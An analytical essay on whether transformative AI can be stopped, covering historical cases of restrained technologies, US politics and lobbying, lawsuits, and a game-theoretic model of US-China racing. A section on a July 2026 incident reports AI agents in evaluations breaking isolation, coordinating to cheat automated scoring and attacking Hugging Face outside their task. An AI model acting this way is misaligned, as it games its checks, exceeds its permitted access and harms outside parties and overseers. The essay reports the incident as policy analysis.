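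Barnett and colleagues treat nuclear weapons as the real test, because nothing else could replace them. The record is more mixed than they suggest. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, and today nine do. States have started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Sweden, for instance, had the necessary capability by the late 1950s and formally gave up in 1968. *Efficacy of AI activism*, an essay on protest and technology, attributes the decision to doubts about the bomb's deterrent value, the competing costs of the welfare state and a shift in public opinion.

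Still, the inevitability argument requires only one builder, and several countries did build the bomb. The nuclear record therefore offers much more hope of limiting a technology's spread than of preventing the technology altogether. Lovely replies that even the first bomb need not have been built when it was, since the United States was racing a German effort that it wrongly believed to be ahead. He quotes the historian Philip Zelikow, who doubts that anyone can say when, "or possibly even if", a bomb would have followed had the Americans not built one during the war. This is one historian's judgement, and neither he nor Barnett and colleagues can observe what would have happened otherwise.

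### Which cases to count

Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI governance, has collected many more cases. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) presents the early results, covering technologies that came late and others that people considered and dropped. Weavers worked for five thousand years without the flying shuttle. English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned "death dust", a radiological weapon, and Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima was never carried out. In comments on the project, Maas says the longer list has about 160 candidates, many of which need further analysis.

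Maas argues that even a long list of cases probably understates how often people hold back from a technology. People remember dangerous new weapons and failed treaties, but a weapon that nobody built gets little mention, if anyone recorded it at all. Hindsight adds to the problem because once a government has cancelled a project, people tend to assume that the technology could never have worked and that the government would have raced to build it if it could have.

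The opposite mistake is to credit restraint when a technology was merely unprofitable. Maas suggests that electric cars lost to petrol cars in the early 20th century partly because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine. But batteries lagged far behind petrol engines for most of the century, so it is unclear how much this attitude mattered. Cost also helped end work on nuclear-powered aircraft. Maas acknowledges this problem and finds that decision-makers often thought a technology too expensive or were caught up in political infighting. Real concern about risk, treaties, international standing or public pressure seems to explain only "a few cases". Those are the cases relevant to deliberately blocking AI, and they are far fewer than the 160.

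Nobody can tell which mistake is larger, because nobody has a list of everything people might have built. The cases can show that valuable technologies sometimes go unbuilt, but not how often.

Grace tries to avoid the problem of unprofitable technologies by listing ones she thinks have substantial economic value and that people have slowed for reasons of safety or ethics. One is a vaccine against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. The U.S. Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of such vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s. She concludes that slowing a technology is ordinary and that economic forces are weaker than people assume. However, she presents many of the entries as guesses, and the list is weaker evidence than a detailed study of a few cases would be.

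AI Impacts has since done such studies of nuclear power, geoengineering and human challenge trials. In geoengineering, aircraft or balloons might spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. The group estimates this could bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year at a cost of $1–10 billion, but scientists and activists have prevented most of the research. For example, a Harvard-led team planned a test in Sweden that would have released no particles. Environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents indigenous people in the region, objected, and Harvard's advisory committee put the test on hold.

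Challenge trials deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. They might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month, but the first covid challenge trial took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines. AI Impacts attributes this partly to officials' incentives, since they take the blame if they approve something harmful but rarely if they delay something good. If Pfizer had infected volunteers in defiance of the rules, it would have lost its standing in medicine and might not have survived. This matters for the inevitability argument because laws and social norms can reduce the advantage that a technology gives its builder.

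AI Impacts' biggest reservation about its three cases is that the benefits of a cooler planet or an earlier vaccine would be spread across society, and no single company could collect most of them. The cases are therefore weaker evidence of how people behave when a technology's builder can keep the profits.

### How AI compares

The table gives a rough comparison of frontier AI with the six restricted technologies.

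| Technology | Commercial value to the builder | Military value | How visible the work is | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA in 1974 | Small at first, large later | Uncertain | Low; ordinary laboratories | A small scientific community |
| Human reproductive cloning | Small | Slow to arrive, if any | Low before a birth | Many skilled laboratories |
| Heritable gene editing | Possibly large, but slow | Slow to arrive, if any | Low before a birth | Many skilled laboratories |
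| Civilian nuclear power | Large, but with close substitutes | Indirect, through shared materials and skills | Very high | Few companies, under close state control |
| Supersonic airliners | Doubtful | Little; the ban left military jets alone | Very high | A few manufacturers |
| Biological weapons | None | Disputed | Low; the Soviet Union hid a programme | States with advanced biology |
| Frontier AI | Large, with sales at every stage | Large | Mixed; data centres are visible, but their use is not | Few companies at the frontier, many behind it |

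Commercial value is probably the most important difference. Maas observes that people have found it easier to abandon a technology when the route to it was long, the benefits were uncertain and nothing could be sold along the way. AI companies sell each generation of models while they build the next, and Karnofsky expects PASTA to arrive in much the same way. Much of the money from these sales goes to the companies doing the work, unlike the benefits of geoengineering.

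None of the six offered both profits of this kind and a large military advantage. Barnett and colleagues argue that any country that refuses advanced AI will quickly fall far behind the rest, and the Soviet programme shows that a state may cheat for much less. But this reasoning assumes that the builder can control what it builds. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It*, argues that nobody gains from a superintelligence that kills everyone. If they are right, the second premise is false. Grace similarly points out that the world needs no treaty against eating sand, because almost nobody would benefit from eating it. Such restraint works only if the people in charge believe in the danger, and specialists still disagree widely about it.

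AI development is harder to detect than a nuclear reactor but easier to detect than a gene-editing laboratory. Inspectors can recognise a nuclear plant early in its construction. A data centre is just as hard to hide, but from the outside one that trains a dangerous model may look much like one that updates a search engine. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which argues for preparing a global halt, concedes that no historical analogy is perfect and that AI may need more monitoring than other technologies for this reason.

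AI is easier to block because it has few developers. Only a few companies can train frontier models, and several stages of chip production depend on one or a few firms. Heninger also argues that preventing an invention is much easier than stopping others from copying it. By his count, only the United States and France developed nuclear weapons independently. Innovation tends to cluster in a few cities, and when regulation destroys a cluster, it usually does not reappear abroad. The failed controls on encryption suggest how hard it would be to contain a dangerous model once it exists, since people can copy a model far more easily than a bomb.

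AI restrictions may also have to work better than earlier ones did. Two nuclear plants produce about twice as much waste as one, so a rule that prevents most plants prevents most of the harm. The Chinese gene-editing case was a serious breach, but it did not endanger the world. A single powerful AI system might cause a global disaster. AI Impacts warns that, if so, matching the success of nuclear regulation would not be enough.

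The restriction would also start later than the taboo on geoengineering research, which took hold while the field was tiny. That taboo weakened after the editor of a major climate journal broke it, and within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold. AI already has a huge research community and is part of daily life, and *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that restraint will become politically harder as economies and armed forces come to depend on AI. That is a reason to leave existing models in use, which would make a halt less disruptive.

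### Permanent refusal and delay

The inevitability argument includes no date by which a technology must be developed. Barnett and colleagues answer the example of cloning by saying that one generation is too short to tell, but they could say the same after two or three. That makes the claim hard to refute, but of little use to a government deciding whether a restriction could last ten years or fifty. Grace describes a related assumption that if people can't stall AI forever, they can't stall it at all.

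Barnett and colleagues accept that governments may be able to delay a technology with overwhelming advantages, and deny only that governments can forgo it entirely. Barnett, one of the strongest advocates of inevitability, had gone further in his earlier essay on an indefinite pause. As AI Impacts summarises it, he argued that existing institutions might stop AI research for 50 years through steadily tightening rules. A halt of that length starting now would last until the 2070s, which would upset most forecasts. Karnofsky, for example, gave transformative AI even odds of arriving well before then.

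Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, is more pessimistic in *The Coming Wave*. The Ottoman Empire did without a printing press until 1727, and Japan's shoguns kept out most foreign technology for almost 300 years, but Suleyman counts both as failures because the technologies eventually spread anyway. *Efficacy of AI activism* replies that restraint can fail in the long run and still matter, since even a short pause might be vital for safety. Japan's restrictions lasted far longer than that, but both societies were delaying inventions that already existed elsewhere, and a country that kept AI out in this way would not stop others from building it.

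Heninger finds that most of the evidence for worldwide pauses concerns periods of about 50 years, and the cases here fit that. The American ban on supersonic flight has lasted 53 years, the treaty against biological weapons 54 (with one large violation), and the ban on human cloning about 30. None has lasted long enough to count as a permanent refusal, and the supersonic ban may soon end because engineers expect to meet a noise limit. These cases are therefore evidence that societies can delay a technology for decades, mostly when it has substitutes, yields benefits slowly or brings its builders little profit. AI has none of these features, so a delay of several decades is probably closer to the best case for a restriction than to the expected one.

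How long any delay lasts will also depend on whether people think it is worth attempting one. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) argues that essays by AI company leaders present the decisions of particular firms and investors as a historical process that nobody chose. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to Mechanize, Drago rejects total determinism and thinks that people can still favour some technologies over others. Lovely asks why anyone who believes AI is inevitable would bother to argue for it. Barnett and colleagues' reason is that they want it sooner, which concedes that human choices affect the date. A senator who accepts that AI is inevitable but misses this concession may never try to legislate.

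Heninger thinks there is much less evidence that a refusal could last 1,000 years. He doubts that even a global police state, which some people assume would be necessary, would last that long, because each generation would have to persuade the next that it was worth keeping.

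## Politics and money inside one country

To block transformative AI at home, a government would need the legal power to forbid it, a majority willing to use that power, and an agency able to judge which models are dangerous. It would also have to accept the economic cost for as long as the rule lasted. The United States is the most important case because most of the leading developers are American.

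### Law, votes and the president

Legal power is probably the smallest difficulty. Congress can regulate interstate commerce, and training a model in order to sell access to it is plainly commerce. Developers would challenge a ban in court, perhaps arguing that model code is protected speech or that a law against possessing a model takes their property without compensation. Neither argument would obviously defeat a carefully drafted law.

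A president acting alone could do much less. In 2023 Joe Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial mobilisation, to make developers report their largest training runs. Donald Trump revoked it on returning to office in January 2025. The Supreme Court also held in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of vast economic and political significance, which would surely include halting AI development.

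A lasting block therefore requires a statute, which normally takes a majority in the House, 60 of 100 senators to end debate, and either the president's signature or two thirds of both chambers to override a veto. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered the Sanders-Casar bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder AI rules. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress, about half of them aimed at reducing harms. Any that have not passed by January 2027, including the Sanders-Casar bill, will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

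Trump's term runs until January 2029, and his position has changed less than the headlines suggest. On 13 September, the day after Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump blamed "very negative forces" for raising fears about things that "won't happen", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. The next day he called the fear of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). But he had already said "we could put guardrails" on 13 September. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed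 careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

Trump may now accept some testing or security rules, but a president who opposes all robust regulation is very unlikely to sign a ban. A block before 2029 would therefore probably need a veto-proof majority in Congress or a further change of mind from Trump.

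The government also lacks an agency with the power to refuse a model. In early August it set up a security review of advanced models before release, but the scheme is voluntary and its terms were still unclear in mid-September. The Sanders-Casar bill would create a department with the power to refuse models. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. The government would be competing with the companies for the same small pool of specialists.

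### What stopping would cost

The direct losses would fall first on a handful of companies. By late October, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending on data centres, leases, equipment and energy, according to a Bloomberg tally reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). Alphabet alone had committed more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier. About $1.3 trillion of the total is for future leases, some of them 30 years long. The total is rough because each company reports its commitments differently and some of the money is not for data centres.

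Other investors are increasingly exposed too. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, projects that the same five companies' capital spending will exceed $800 billion in 2026 and pass their combined operating cash flow for the first time. The companies cover the gap with leases, joint ventures, private credit and securitised debt, which bring in banks, property funds and private lenders. He expects the American build-out to require about $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, or 3.6% of GDP a year, more than the canals, railways or electrification took at their height. If he is right, the number of institutions with a reason to oppose a ban will grow every year.

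AI developers have based their own plans on continued growth. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and that the company had about $895 billion in future spending commitments. At that quarter's rate, Anthropic would need about 13 years to bring in that much revenue. It needs to grow much more, and much of that growth probably depends on better models.

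The cost to the country as a whole looks much smaller, at least in the short run. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to simulate the American economy without the boom. He estimated that the data-centre build-out had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because the companies import roughly three quarters of what they buy. The build-out and the accompanying rise in share prices together had raised it by about 0.6%. If the build-out ended and the share gains disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter point lower in the second, but there would be "nothing resembling a recession".

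Some industries might benefit from a halt. Furman notes that the extra demand from AI pushes up interest rates, which hurts housing. Spending on non-residential construction other than data centres and power has also fallen by 13% in a year, after adjusting for construction costs.

The simulation may understate the effects of a ban. Furman stresses that it is only one model, and it leaves out any productivity gains from AI. A sudden legal halt could also cause defaults among heavily indebted builders. Share prices also matter politically in a way that GDP may not. Seven companies account for about two fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so anyone with a pension fund would see the loss within days.

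The present benefits are modest, however. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper mostly completed in June, finds that AI has so far had small effects on jobs and productivity, and that most firms use it lightly or not at all. The largest loss from blocking AI would therefore be future benefits, which few voters are likely to miss because they have not yet had them.

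The cost also depends on what the law forbids. If it banned only the training of stronger models, companies could keep using their data centres to run existing ones, and much of the investment would keep some value. A law that also covered today's frontier models, as the Sanders-Casar bill seems to, would destroy far more of the investment's value.

### Why concentrated losers usually win

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why small groups with a lot at stake tend to defeat large groups whose members each have a little at stake. A company that stands to lose billions from a regulation will pay for lobbyists even if nobody else does. A citizen who would benefit slightly has almost no effect on whether the regulation passes, and if it passes they will benefit whether or not they helped, so it makes sense for them to leave the work to others. If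 everyone reasons like this, the large group hardly organises at all.

AI fits this pattern unusually well. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors gave before the 2026 midterm elections. The money went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they act independently of candidates, and to "dark money" groups, which do not disclose their donors. That is about 0.006% of the $3 trillion in commitments. American adults could match it for less than a dollar each, but no one person's dollar would make a difference. If the danger is as great as Karnofsky fears, most of the people who would benefit from avoiding it have not been born, so they cannot donate or vote.

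Lobbying costs even less. POGO found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 60% more than a year earlier. Meta alone spent $5.9 million, the most of any big technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*).

These totals do not measure opposition to regulation precisely. Anthropic, which asks for binding rules, is among the political donors in the Campaign Legal Center's count, and POGO notes that the companies disagree. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI therefore went too far when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". The main groups opposing regulation had a narrower aim than preventing a ban. According to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), super PACs backed by OpenAI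 and the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wanted to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who promoted them.

The cryptocurrency and AI industries spent $250 million between them on the election, but their side lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning, according to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). In those twelve races, they had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed also lost. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) points out that the groups could still advertise a good record, because they had also backed many candidates who were certain to win.

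The results show that industry money could not protect its candidates from whatever else was moving voters, so legislators who were afraid to support AI regulation because of a super PAC now have less reason to be. The results do not establish that voters rejected AI companies. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, so many of these Republicans might have lost anyway, and White's totals include cryptocurrency money.

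### When the public wins

Large, unorganised groups sometimes win. The political scientist James Q. Wilson called this "entrepreneurial politics", because it usually takes a politician or campaigner who can turn scattered public feeling into pressure on Congress. Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on the drug industry in 1959, and by mid-1962 his bill was in serious trouble. Then Americans learned that thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies abroad, and that one reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration had kept it off the American market. Kefauver succeeded partly because he already had a bill ready when people began to care, and Congress unanimously passed a stronger version of it that autumn.

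Public concern about AI is already broad. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll for the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, in which 64% of American adults said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". About 8 in 10 thought it "extremely" or "very" important that the government keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. Two thirds disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), the pollsters' summary, puts protecting workers level with human control as a government priority.

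CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a September poll, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not halt it, and that they were optimistic about its scientific uses. This suggests that a slowdown or conditional approval could win majority support, but a permanent ban probably could not. Polls do not show how many people would change their vote over AI. Few respondents to the AP-NORC poll thought either party had an advantage on the issue, which suggests that neither has yet lost much support by failing to act.

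Data centres have produced more organised opposition because their harms are local. A resident who expects noise, water shortages or a higher electricity bill has a strong personal reason to attend a planning meeting. The Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed the construction of AI data centres in their area. Advocates of a halt can find allies among these residents, but many would be satisfied if the company built somewhere else, which would do nothing to block transformative AI.

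The industry is also divided, which may help advocates of restraint more than the polls do. Legislators find it hard to act against an industry when everyone with technical knowledge says the fears are foolish. In September Altman wrote that "we need to pace the frontier", and Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called this a rare moment of agreement among competitors, but said there were strong pressures against it. More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei, signed a petition asking the government to help "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

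A smaller number of employees want much more than that. Several endorsed the Sanders-Casar bill by name, according to Cappelletti. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, thought superintelligence could go extremely well or extremely badly and that nobody should gamble on which. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, speaking personally, thought the "most likely outcome" of the present course was an existential catastrophe. These employees are risking their careers, so their statements deserve to be taken seriously, but they are a small, self-selected group, and none of their employers has endorsed the bill.

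### The accident of July 2026

People who expect politics to change often expect an accident to change it. The best test of that expectation so far is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was evaluating AI agents on hacking exercises, some of which were unintentionally impossible. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, largely about how to cheat the automated scoring, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Their main purpose seems to have been to find out how the scoring worked, although early accounts suggested they were trying to steal the answers. Agents took part even though they recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside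 their task.

One of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the incident was "a major warning shot" and "might be the last one we get". The table shows the main political responses over the following months.

| Date in 2026 | Response | Effect on developers |
|---|---|---|
| Early August | Federal security review of models before release | Voluntary |
| 12 September | Amodei's call for a slowdown, which Altman and Musk supported | Promises from Anthropic and OpenAI to admit outside evaluators |
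| 18 September | Order by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to speed up a state law on independent oversight | Earlier oversight under an existing law |
| 23 September | Sanders-Casar bill | None unless it passes |
| 16 November | California's lawsuit against OpenAI | Depends on the court |

The accident did not lead Congress to pass a law or any government to set a binding limit on training. Two months later the president was still calling the underlying fear a hoax.

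Some of the responses might also have happened without the attack. The connection is clear for Amodei, who gave the attack as one of his two main reasons for changing his position, and for California's lawsuit, which is directly about it. But Sanders had been campaigning against AI development since at least March, and public worries about data centres have their own causes. Cappelletti cites a poll in which 53% of Americans were "extremely" or "very" concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier.

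The comparison with thalidomide helps explain the July attack's limited effect. Newspapers could print photographs of the children thalidomide injured, and any parent could understand what had happened. The July attack killed nobody, its direct victim was a technology company, and explaining it takes several paragraphs. It seems to have changed the minds of people who already followed AI closely much more than it changed Congress. An accident that killed people or emptied bank accounts would probably have a larger effect. But advocates of a ban cannot rely on one, since the danger they fear most is an event people could not recover from. Legislators also tend to write rules against the accident they have just seen, so they might require stricter isolation of tests instead of limiting what companies build.

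METR's investigation also gives some idea of the work a licensing agency would face. OpenAI invited three researchers, who spent six days there and had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts to analyze. They had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that METR describes as "often-unreliable", and OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information from the published account. A regulator would need a legal right to the same records and enough staff to read them for every frontier company before a model caused harm.

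### Going to court

Opponents of frontier AI who cannot win a majority can go to court instead. On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), they are using California's laws against unfair business practices to ask the court to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely partly on warnings by the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

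A complete victory would effectively block transformative AI without any new statute. Such a victory seems unlikely, because judges are usually reluctant to settle so large a question under a general consumer-protection law, and appeals could last for years. The suit could still force companies to disclose internal documents about risk. It could also discourage candid warnings if executives learn that these will be quoted against them.

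In its own suit, filed four days later, California seeks a more familiar remedy. The Los Angeles Times reports in *California sues OpenAI* (2026) that the state calls the Hugging Face attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. If the state wins, carelessness will become more expensive for every developer. That could slow companies down, but any company that could afford the precautions and the occasional penalty would be free to continue.

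### Do the companies want rules that protect them?

Many critics distrust any restriction that AI companies support. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often obtain the regulation that governs them and shape it for their own benefit. American aviation is a standard example. From 1938 to 1978, airlines needed a federal board's permission to fly interstate routes, and the board admitted no new major carriers.

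AI licensing could work the same way. A company with billions in revenue can pay lawyers and evaluators and wait a long time for approval, while a new competitor may not be able to. The leading companies would also help write the technical standards, since they employ so many of the experts. And an agreement among them to slow down would look a lot like a cartel, which competition law exists to prevent.

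This objection is a good reason to examine the details of a rule, but it does not show that the danger is invented. An airline that benefits from safety regulation may still be right that aircraft can crash. The objection also applies much more strongly to some restrictions than to others. Licensing with high fixed costs protects the leading companies, while a cap on the capability of all new models does nearly the opposite, because the leading companies have to stop while their rivals catch up, and customers can choose among many similar products. This may be one reason company leaders ask for pacing and approval rather than a halt.

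Some AI companies paid for campaigns against state AI laws, which suggests they don't expect all regulation to help them. A sceptic could plausibly reply that these campaigns are also self-interested, since one weak federal law would suit the companies better than several strict state laws. The practical response is to write rules that companies can't easily turn to their own advantage. For example, legislators could apply the heaviest duties only to the largest developers, pay evaluators from public funds, and leave states free to pass stricter laws. If a company says it wants regulation but opposes all of these measures, critics are probably right to suspect that it only wants rules that benefit it.

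### The European Union and China

The European Union has passed much of the legislation that the United States lacks. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and allows the European Commission to order a model off the market. However, the Act mostly does not cover research before release, and few frontier developers are European. The EU could therefore deny American companies a large market but could not stop them from building transformative AI at home. An amendment in July also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

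China's government would have the least trouble imposing a halt. In 2021 it banned cryptocurrency mining and trading within a few months, although the country had hosted a large share of the world's Bitcoin mining. Since 2023 it has required security assessments for many generative AI services before the public can use them, though the rules exempt research not offered to the public. Chinese companies cannot fund a rival party or defeat a hostile legislator. But China's leaders regard AI as a source of growth and national power, and they would have to change their minds before they imposed a halt. They could also lift it as quickly as they imposed it, because no independent court or opposition party could hold them to it.

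## Rivalry between countries and the incentive to hold back

A common objection to any national halt, including one by the United States or China, is that rival countries would carry on. According to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Trump told reporters in September that "whoever wins with AI wins".

1. If the United States stops, China will not.
2. China can build transformative AI without American help, so an American halt would only change who builds it first.
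3. It would be worse if China built it first, because Chinese developers would be less careful, because a world order shaped by the Chinese government would be worse, or both.
4. So the United States should not stop.

China's ability to carry on alone is uncertain. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the U.S. Treasury secretary, said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in making its own AI chips. A lead of that size would let the United States slow down for a while and still be ahead. Bessent instead concluded that American laboratories must keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A lead in chips doesn't guarantee an equal lead in models, since Chinese companies can buy some foreign chips and have rented others in data centres abroad.

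The claim that China would be less careful than the United States is hard to check. A Chinese official could make the same claim about the United States, and at most one of the two claims can be true.

The argument also treats China's decision as fixed, although it may depend on what the United States does. Even if every premise is true, it follows only that the United States should not stop alone. Whether both countries would stop together depends on their incentives.

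### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

People who make the race argument often assume that the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting no matter what the other does, but both are worse off if both defect than if both cooperate. Without outside enforcement of a deal, rational players defect.

A stag hunt is more hopeful. Two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, but either can catch a hare alone. Each does best to stay at their post if they expect the other to stay, and to go after a hare if they expect the other to leave. Both outcomes are stable, so the result depends on what each hunter expects.

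Carlsmith argues that a race to superintelligence could be a stag hunt, because a catastrophe would be so bad that a country might not want to rush if its rival held back. In his example, which uses illustrative numbers, a country believes the risk of extinction is 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes.

What the country should do also depends on how much it values each outcome. Suppose, again for illustration, that extinction scores 0, a world order led by the country itself scores 1, and one led by the rival scores *x*, between 0 and 1. If neither country rushes, they share the eventual order, which scores (1 + *x*)/2. If both rush, each finishes first half the time. The rival sees the game the same way from its own side.

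An *x* of 0.5 means the country's leaders would be indifferent between the rival's order and an even chance of their own order or extinction. The results below are each outcome's score multiplied by the chance of surviving to see it.

| What the two countries do | The country's score | If *x* = 0.05 | If *x* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It rushes, the rival holds back | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both hold back | 0.45(1 + *x*) | 0.47 | 0.68 |
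| Both rush | 0.25 + 0.2*x* | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| It holds back, the rival rushes | 0.4*x* | 0.02 | 0.20 |

If the rival holds back, rushing scores 0.5 and holding back scores 0.45(1 + *x*), so holding back is better when *x* is above 1/9. If the rival rushes, rushing scores 0.25 + 0.2*x* and holding back scores 0.4*x*, so rushing is better for every *x* up to 1. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when *x* is below 1/9 and a stag hunt when it is above.

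One ninth is a low threshold, because leaders with an *x* below it would rather take an eight-in-nine chance of extinction and a one-in-nine chance of their own order than accept the rival's order for certain. Some leaders may feel that way, but the preference is extreme.

The prisoner's dilemma also depends on each country believing it is the safer developer. If both accepted that the risk was 55% no matter which of them built superintelligence first, the game would be a stag hunt for every *x* between 0 and 1.

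Even in a stag hunt, the countries may race, because holding back is worthwhile only if the rival is likely enough to do the same. Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. When *x* is 0.5, holding back scores 0.2 + 0.475*p* on average and rushing scores 0.35 + 0.15*p*, so holding back is better once *p* exceeds about 46%. The required chance is 84% when *x* is 0.2 and 22.5% when *x* is 0.8. A country therefore needs less trust in its rival if losing the race would be more bearable, so a credible promise to share the benefits of AI could encourage restraint.

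This is why Carlsmith worries about self-fulfilling prophecies. If American officials keep saying that China will obviously race, Chinese officials have more reason to expect the United States to race, and so more reason to race themselves.

Carlsmith also describes a case where holding back is best whatever the rival does. This could happen if two rushed projects were much more dangerous than one, because either could go wrong independently. With *x* at 0.5, the risk of extinction when both countries rush would have to be above about 73%.

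The game leaves out a lot, including that there are more than two countries and that each can change course after seeing what the others do. If a country could detect a rival's rush early enough to catch up, it would lose much less by holding back. With *x* at 0.5, its score for holding back against a rival that rushed would rise from 0.20 to nearly 0.35, about what it would get by rushing from the start. Reliable monitoring could therefore make restraint sensible even between governments that distrust each other.

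### When one side sees little danger

The result changes if a country thinks the risk of extinction is negligible, because rushing is then better whatever its rival does. Against a rival that holds back, rushing scores 1 and holding back scores (1 + *x*)/2. Against a rival that rushes, rushing scores (1 + *x*)/2 and holding back scores *x*.

Such a country would also gain nothing from a treaty. By its own estimate, it scores (1 + *x*)/2 whether both countries rush or both hold back, and a treaty would delay the benefits of AI. Carlsmith points out that this is worse than a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players would want an enforceable deal.

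One country like this is enough to start a race. A rival that takes the danger seriously still does better by rushing if it knows the other will rush regardless. With *x* at 0.5, the rival then scores 0.35 by its own figures, about half of what it would have scored if both had held back.

The lower a country's *x*, the more danger it would have to see before holding back. Suppose the risk from rushing is the same whoever rushes, and that mutual restraint always cuts it to a fifth, as in Carlsmith's example, where the risk falls from 50% to 10%. A country with an *x* of 0.5 would then join a rival in holding back only if it put the risk from rushing above about 29%. With an *x* of 0.8, the threshold would be about 12%.

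Many people who are seriously worried about AI give lower figures than these. ABC News reports that a leading safety researcher at Anthropic put the chance that AI could "kill all humans" over the next decade at 10%. In this version of the game, even a 10% risk would not be enough to make a government that strongly dislikes its rival hold back. A government that gave great weight to future generations might see extinction as far worse than a world order led by any rival. Its *x* would then be close to 1, and a small risk would be enough to make it hold back.

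Whether the two countries hold back may therefore depend as much on agreeing about the danger as on trusting each other. Their public statements in autumn 2026 give some idea of how far they are from doing either.

### The Security Council session of September 2026

On 23 September 2026, the United Nations Security Council held a meeting on AI convened by France. Amodei, Altman and Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, addressed it. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that Amodei said AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole" if managed poorly, and that Altman said "we could lose control of the future to AI".

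Both asked governments for safeguards. Amodei wanted countries to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common testing standards. These measures could be part of a system of conditional approval, but they would not block transformative AI by themselves. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that Britain would make control of AI central to its 2027 G20 presidency and seek a single set of global safety standards.

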